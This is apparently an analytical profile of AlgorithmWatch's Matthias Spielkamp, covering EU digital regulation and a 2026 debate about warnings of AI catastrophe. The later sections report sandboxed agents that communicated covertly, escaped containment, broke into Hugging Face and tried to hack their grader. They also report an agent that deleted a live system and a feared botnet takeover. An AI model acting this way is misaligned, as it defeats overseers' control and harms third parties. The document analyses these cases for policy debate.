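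The industry witnesses agreed with AlgorithmWatch more about the regulator than about burdens and national additions. Dirk Freytag of BVDW, an association of digital businesses, called central supervision the key to the law. Bitkom (2023), the largest digital industry association, had already asked for the independence of the DSC's head to be written into the law. Freytag wanted at least ten months without fines, and reported that the question-and-answer site gutefrage.net had stopped its own software development to prepare for the DSA. Klaus Müller, the Bundesnetzagentur's president, doubted that the rules required so much. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom opposed any German additions to EU law, including the duty of platforms to name someone in Germany who can receive court papers. Spielkamp wanted to keep that duty despite the legal risk.

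Parliament kept the DSC at the Bundesnetzagentur instead of creating a separate agency. The governing parties amended the bill to make the regulator publish the council's opinions unless they contain confidential material. The committee's chair, Tabea Rößner, said parliament had also given the council its own rights to information, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Tobias Mast Appointed to the Advisory Board of the Coordination Office*. These changes answered part of Spielkamp's complaint, though the council remained advisory. The DSC was still small in October 2025, with 24 posts filled.

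Spielkamp then joined the council. The Greens nominated him, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Beirates bei der Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste* (2024). He represented F5, an alliance of AlgorithmWatch and four other organisations. He attended the first council's first meeting, on 18 September 2024, and its last, on 7 October 2025.

Spielkamp is no longer a member of the Digital Services Coordinator's advisory council. Leibniz-HBI's *Tobias Mast Re-elected as Advisory Board Member at the Coordination Office* (2025) reports that the Bundestag elected a new council on 16 October 2025, on the proposal of the governing parties. The economics ministry appointed its members on 9 December. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Newly composed Advisory Council of the Digital Services Coordinator elects new Chair* (2026) lists twelve members, and he is not among them. His biography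 gives his term as 2024–2026, which is correct only if his term ran until the new council first met on 27 January 2026. The Greens, who had nominated him, had left the government by the time of the council election. This may explain why he lost his seat, although another of their nominees stayed.

Civil society held seven of the 14 seats on the first council and holds five of the 12 on the new one. Both counts are generous because they include a senior public prosecutor and a former state minister. Without those two, civil society had five seats on the first council and has three on the new one.

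### The AI Act

Spielkamp has said less about the AI Act under his own name. He discussed the Act's achievements and challenges in December 2023, the month negotiators agreed on the text, according to a notice from a Munich research centre, MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2023). In the European AI Fund interview, he said such a law should define which uses of AI a democratic society accepts, and that authorities should be able to enforce it against both companies and governments.

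AlgorithmWatch developed this into detailed demands. Its 2021 submission on the Commission's proposal names no individual author. *Draft AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of the submission, calls for the law to cover systems according to their effects on people rather than their type of technology. It also calls for an impact assessment of every system, a public list of all systems that authorities use, and a ban on any biometric recognition in public spaces that could lead to mass surveillance.

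The final law met some of these demands. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024), in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, credited it with mandatory rights assessments, an EU database of high-risk systems (those in sensitive areas such as hiring or public benefits), and a right to an explanation for people affected. But they considered its limits on facial recognition minimal. The limits did not cover private companies, and the vague "threat" of an offence could be enough for the police to search recorded footage. The act also let governments exempt anything they deemed relevant to national security, and exempted police and migration authorities from publishing which high-risk systems they use.

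This is close to the outcome Spielkamp had warned about, since the act requires high-risk systems to be accurate but permits much of the surveillance he wanted to prohibit. Member states can adopt stricter rules, and AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations asked Germany for a complete ban. In July 2026, AlgorithmWatch still listed a national ban on remote biometric identification among its declared lobbying aims.

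### The AI Omnibus

The EU changed the AI Act before most of the duties for high-risk systems had begun to apply. The Council gave its final approval to the amending law, the AI Omnibus, on 29 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, must now comply by 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those built into regulated products by 2 August 2028, a year later.

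AlgorithmWatch opposed the change in a joint analysis with European Digital Rights (EDRi), ARTICLE 19, Access Now, Amnesty International, Danes je nov dan, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Lafede – justícia global and Politiscope. The nine organisations argue in *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of the analysis, that people will go longer without safeguards while authorities and employers already use such systems. They also think the EU has taught companies to treat the time before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. They criticise the Commission for acting without a proper impact assessment.

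They object to several permanent changes too. The AI Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even if the system is used in a sensitive area. The Commission wanted to abolish the duty to register such decisions in a public database. The final law keeps the duty but requires less information, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a wrong classification. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery towards the separate rules for machines. The organisations fear that those rules will protect workers from injury but not from software that monitors them or sets their pace.

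The organisations also object that the Omnibus makes it easier to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They accept that detecting bias matters, but worry that such processing will become normal. This objection fits poorly with Spielkamp's skin cancer example, because a developer can hardly find out whether its software fails people of colour without data that show who they are. If Spielkamp wants to hold the developer responsible for the result, he needs some version of this exception, with strict limits on what else the developer may do with the data.

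The best argument for the delay is that companies did not know how to comply. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that companies were concerned about the original date because there were too few technical standards and guidelines. Standards turn a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into something a company can test. Without them, each company has to guess, and large companies can afford better lawyers. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a commissioned white paper based on interviews, adds that the AI Act overlaps with rules for medical devices, machinery and financial services, and that smaller firms often struggle to tell which rules apply. Supporters of the delay can reasonably conclude that these compliance costs make European companies less competitive without protecting anyone.

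Both sides agree that the standards were late, and the nine organisations say that the Commission should have worked on them in time. The dispute over the delay is therefore about whether that failure should burden companies, through legal uncertainty, or the people whom the systems are used to assess. The missing standards justify a postponement at most. They are no reason to let a provider disclose less about its decision to exempt itself. The overlap between laws, however, is a good reason to simplify the rules for machinery.

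Interviews can show where companies get confused, but not how much the confusion costs them or how many products they abandon because of it. Testing the competitiveness argument would require compliance costs per system for firms of different sizes, and cases in which a company dropped a product because of these duties and not for lack of customers. The case against the delay needs evidence of harm between August 2026 and December 2027 that the postponed duties would probably have prevented. Regulators could settle much of the dispute about registration by taking a random sample of the systems that providers have declared not to be high-risk and checking how many of those declarations are wrong.

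The delay will have served its stated purpose if the standards are ready well before December 2027 and companies use them. If the standards are ready and the Commission postpones the duties again anyway, the organisations will have been right about the precedent.

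## Warnings of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 the most prominent warnings about AI came from inside the companies building it. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces them to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, then estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

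Spielkamp replied on 14 September with *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event", 2026), a guest commentary for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. He opens with a 1911 poem about the end of the world, which he links to the fear of Halley's Comet, and complains that such a pleasantly creepy story is terribly hard to compete with. He accepts that current AI can do serious harm but rejects the idea that the harm strikes like a comet, with nobody to answer for it.

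### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models. Capabilities could then grow faster than people learn to understand and control them. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. He had already noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now wrote most of the leading AI companies' software, though it could hardly program at all four years earlier.

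His other reason is an incident at OpenAI in July, in which a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei worries about a group of agents that is just as badly aligned and more capable. He writes that in six to twelve months, such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Spielkamp shortens this to a warning that a swarm could take over the internet in that time unless development slows down. Amodei's claim is more conditional, because he describes what agents could do if companies failed to fix the faults that showed in July.

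Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
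3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He does not want to stop training models. He also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world and researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Current models show the relevant failures, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

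### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from outside systems. Fortunato (2026) reports in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that around 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Some eventually got out of their sandboxes and into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to the task without being asked, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

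In *Das Problem ist nicht rebellische KI*, an essay for the German humanist news service hpd, Paul Adrich compares AI agents to a robot locked in a room to test whether it can open a box by itself. The robot finds a back door, breaks into a factory that has information about such boxes, and searches the files for instructions. It is still trying to open the box, not rebelling. Adrich thinks the real danger is that agents pursuing a task cross legal and moral limits that their operators took for granted.

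Amodei can point out that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this, and that similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. The incident also supports Spielkamp's position, because OpenAI chose to run the test, supplied the computing power, and used a sandbox with a gap in it. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, calls the episode a failure of supervision and links to a Guardian report that OpenAI's staff had observed warning signs before the hacking caused alarm. Both explanations can be true, since bad alignment can explain what a system tried to do while the company's lack of supervision explains why nobody stopped it.

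### Spielkamp's argument

The commentary contains an argument in five steps:

1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and current generative AI has more of it than a pocket calculator. The risk that it causes harm is therefore considerably greater than with, say, an AI weather model.
2. Hacking, acquiring resources and self-improvement are actions in the real world, and they require computing power, energy, money and access rights.
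3. People grant all of these, so an agent does nothing that people or organisations have not first made possible.
4. An agent with wide powers and no control is therefore a failure of corporate governance, and not a property of the technology.
5. The people who run the company should have to answer for it, under criminal law if necessary.

The first step is a concession by Spielkamp, who wrote in 2019 that a computer that wins at chess has no autonomy. He now treats autonomy as a range of technical abilities, but he still holds that responsibility lies with people.

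He takes the next three steps from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden and author of *The AI Paradox* (Carnegie Council, *Virginia Dignum*). Her essay, from her collection *Thinking in Public*, appeared on 12 September, two days before his. Its title sums up her position: "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might." The legal scholar Matthias Kettemann argues similarly in *Forget the killing machine* that AI systems are not a force of nature descending on society from outside, because people develop and deploy them.

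The third step is the weak point because it combines two different claims. People do make everything an agent does possible, but only in the sense that a homeowner who leaves a window open makes a burglary possible. They do not grant everything an agent uses. Hugging Face did not grant OpenAI's agents access to its systems, and a botnet of the kind Amodei fears would take computing power and electricity from thousands of owners without their consent.

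Gyges similarly argues that anyone who dislikes what today's AI does can unplug it, because it needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from people around the clock. That works for a model in its owner's data centre, but it would work much less well if copies of AI agents, or programs they had written, were running on machines around the world. Evaluators could use an isolated copy of a large network to test whether current agents could keep these running.

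Even when people grant access, they may not have agreed to the result. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an agent that "fixed" a problem by deleting and recreating the live system that customers use, causing a thirteen-hour outage. The article points out that a user can approve 47 operations one by one without any sign of where they lead. So the fourth step needs a different defence from the one Dignum gives it. A company may be at fault because it gave a system wide powers when it could not predict how the system would use them. That is a good argument, but it works only if the system is somewhat unpredictable, which is Amodei's point.

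Spielkamp's argument about language is stronger. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group, which makes them sound like culprits. According to an article on AIhub, the word "autonomous" can have the same effect. For Kant, autonomy is the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, which makes them responsible for what they do. Engineers only mean that a machine runs without someone directing it in real time. Anyone who confuses the two meanings can blame an accident on "autonomous behaviour" and stop looking for the people who should have prevented it.

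### Should anyone go to prison?

Spielkamp notes that the United States has some of the world's toughest laws against hacking and that its governments have at times abused them to threaten activists with draconian sentences. He links to the case of Aaron Swartz, whom prosecutors charged after he downloaded academic articles in bulk. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and Spielkamp thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his employees should have to fear prison, though apparently they do not.

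Spielkamp's complaint about unequal treatment is strong, but intent is a problem for his legal proposal. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, a prosecutor would struggle to use it, however careless the company was. The proposal would need an offence of recklessly or negligently running a dangerous system. Many countries have such offences for other dangerous activities, so the idea isn't outlandish, but Spielkamp does not spell it out.

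Fortunato also argues that liability rules, which require an actor, an action and a harm, fail when the cause lies in thousands of interactions between agents, each reasonable by itself. This is a serious problem when agents from many companies interact, but less so in the July case, because one company ran all the agents and could have stopped the test.

This is consistent with the view that AI agents can act against their operators' intentions. The law has long dealt with such behavior. An employer can be liable for an employee who breaks the rules at work, and a dog's owner for a bite the owner never wanted. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency to AI. Both deal with someone who acts on another's behalf and may not do what that person wanted.

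Amodei also says that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, in a passage that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses. He adds that complying with a new AI law should not protect them, and that American states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. However, Amodei is talking about compensation, while Spielkamp wants the threat of prison.

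### Where they really disagree

Amodei's position is consistent with the title of Spielkamp's commentary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He therefore proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the development of the most advanced AI.

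This is far from asking people to submit to fate, and Spielkamp's charge fits the headlines he mocks better than it fits Amodei. Spielkamp and Amodei disagree about whether a well-run company already knows how to control its agents. Spielkamp's phrase "a failure of corporate governance" implies that it does. Amodei thinks the methods are still immature and researchers need time to improve them. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more pessimistic than either. He complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will make the risks very small, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

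If the methods exist, the threat of punishment gives companies a reason to use them. If they do not, a company can avoid prosecution only by holding back its systems, and the criminal liability Spielkamp proposes would produce the slowdown that Amodei asks for.

The July incident supports Spielkamp on containment, since a tighter sandbox and closer attention to the warning signs would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. But what the agents tried to do once they had the chance supports Amodei. A better sandbox does not change what agents try to do, and companies want to sell agents that work outside sandboxes, with access to email, code and money.

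### Nuclear weapons

Spielkamp compares AI with nuclear weapons, which can do unimaginable and irreversible damage, to show why control and accountability matter. He describes nuclear weapons as more than bombs because they combine a warhead with complex weapon systems and mutual surveillance ("intelligence" in English). That intelligence has failed several times and brought humanity to the edge of disaster. Yet nobody, he writes, argued that the weapons had got out of control and were to blame. People tried, and are still trying, to build controls that prevent a nuclear war.

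The obvious objection is that a warhead does not choose actions or look for a way around its lock, so a lock that works today will work tomorrow if people maintain it. OpenAI's agents found a communication channel that their operators had not planned for, and they attacked the program that was marking their work. Anyone who wants to control such a system has to anticipate what it might try, which the designers of nuclear locks never had to do with the bomb itself.

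Spielkamp's wider description of nuclear weapons helps his argument a little, because the whole nuclear weapons system can behave in ways nobody planned. In 1983, for example, Soviet early-warning equipment reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. But the equipment could only report, and a launch still needed people. An AI agent with access to other computers can act before anyone has looked at what it is doing.

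The comparison with nuclear weapons holds for responsibility but not for prevention. A state is responsible for its arsenal whether or not a warhead can make choices, and a company is likewise responsible for its AI agents. But the nuclear case does not show that controlling AI is mainly a matter of good management. It even gives Amodei some support, because governments negotiated limits on weapons and inspections to verify them rather than relying on punishing people after a nuclear war. His second and third steps would do roughly the same for AI.

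### Does it matter who profits from the warning?

Spielkamp interprets the warnings as boasts. He paraphrases the company heads, cheered on by venture capitalists and share traders, as saying that their products are so powerful that they have trouble controlling them. The timing gives him some reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why the leader of the race should set its speed.

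That question is fair even if the warning is true. A company's interest is a good reason not to let it write the rules, but it is weak evidence that the danger is invented. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula, *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*, in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The formula has no term for who gives the warning. Benthall, a sceptic, also notes that the warnings coincide with planned share sales, but adds that the worry is much older and helped to motivate many founders of AI companies.

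Warnings also come from people without shares to sell. Interviewed by Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, Karl von Wendt points to a 2023 statement supported by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Coxon gave his warning as he left his job.

A speaker's self-interest should count for more when outsiders are less able to check the claim. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated it, so readers need not take Amodei's word that it happened. His forecast of six to twelve months rests on his own judgement, because the July incident gives no basis for that number. Readers have good reason to discount the forecast until someone tests it. Spielkamp seems to see that hype and danger can go together. He quotes the technology critic Brian Merchant, who asks whether the reports are hype,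 "doom marketing", a real threat to infrastructure, or a sign that AI companies have too much power and dangerous products, and answers "yes".

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, treats the warnings more plainly as a tactic. The title of his essay calls "existential risk" the AI industry's most successful strategy. According to his AlgorithmWatch author page, *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril*, most 20th-century businesses that faced unfavourable evidence and the threat of regulation defended themselves by sowing doubt about the science. The big AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed.

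If warnings of AI catastrophe are a strategy against regulation, they should draw lawmakers away from present harms such as biased hiring software. That may happen, since politicians have limited time. But the clearest recent retreat, the EU's delay of its duties for high-risk AI systems, was based on missing technical standards and the cost of compliance. Amodei's November proposals also fit the theory badly, because they would add binding duties and keep existing liability. A better test would be to compare what the companies say about catastrophe with what their lobbyists ask for when a parliament debates hiring software, surveillance or benefits.

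The suspicion that talk about AI serves the industry predates the September warnings. It appears in the introduction to Spielkamp's 2023 article for Forum Umwelt und Entwicklung, though an editor may have written that introduction. The suspicion resembles Kayser-Bril's thesis but concerns the AI debate in general, not extinction. In his review of 2023, Kayser-Bril wrote that the rise of generative models had brought "a new level of danger", so he was not playing down the technology either.
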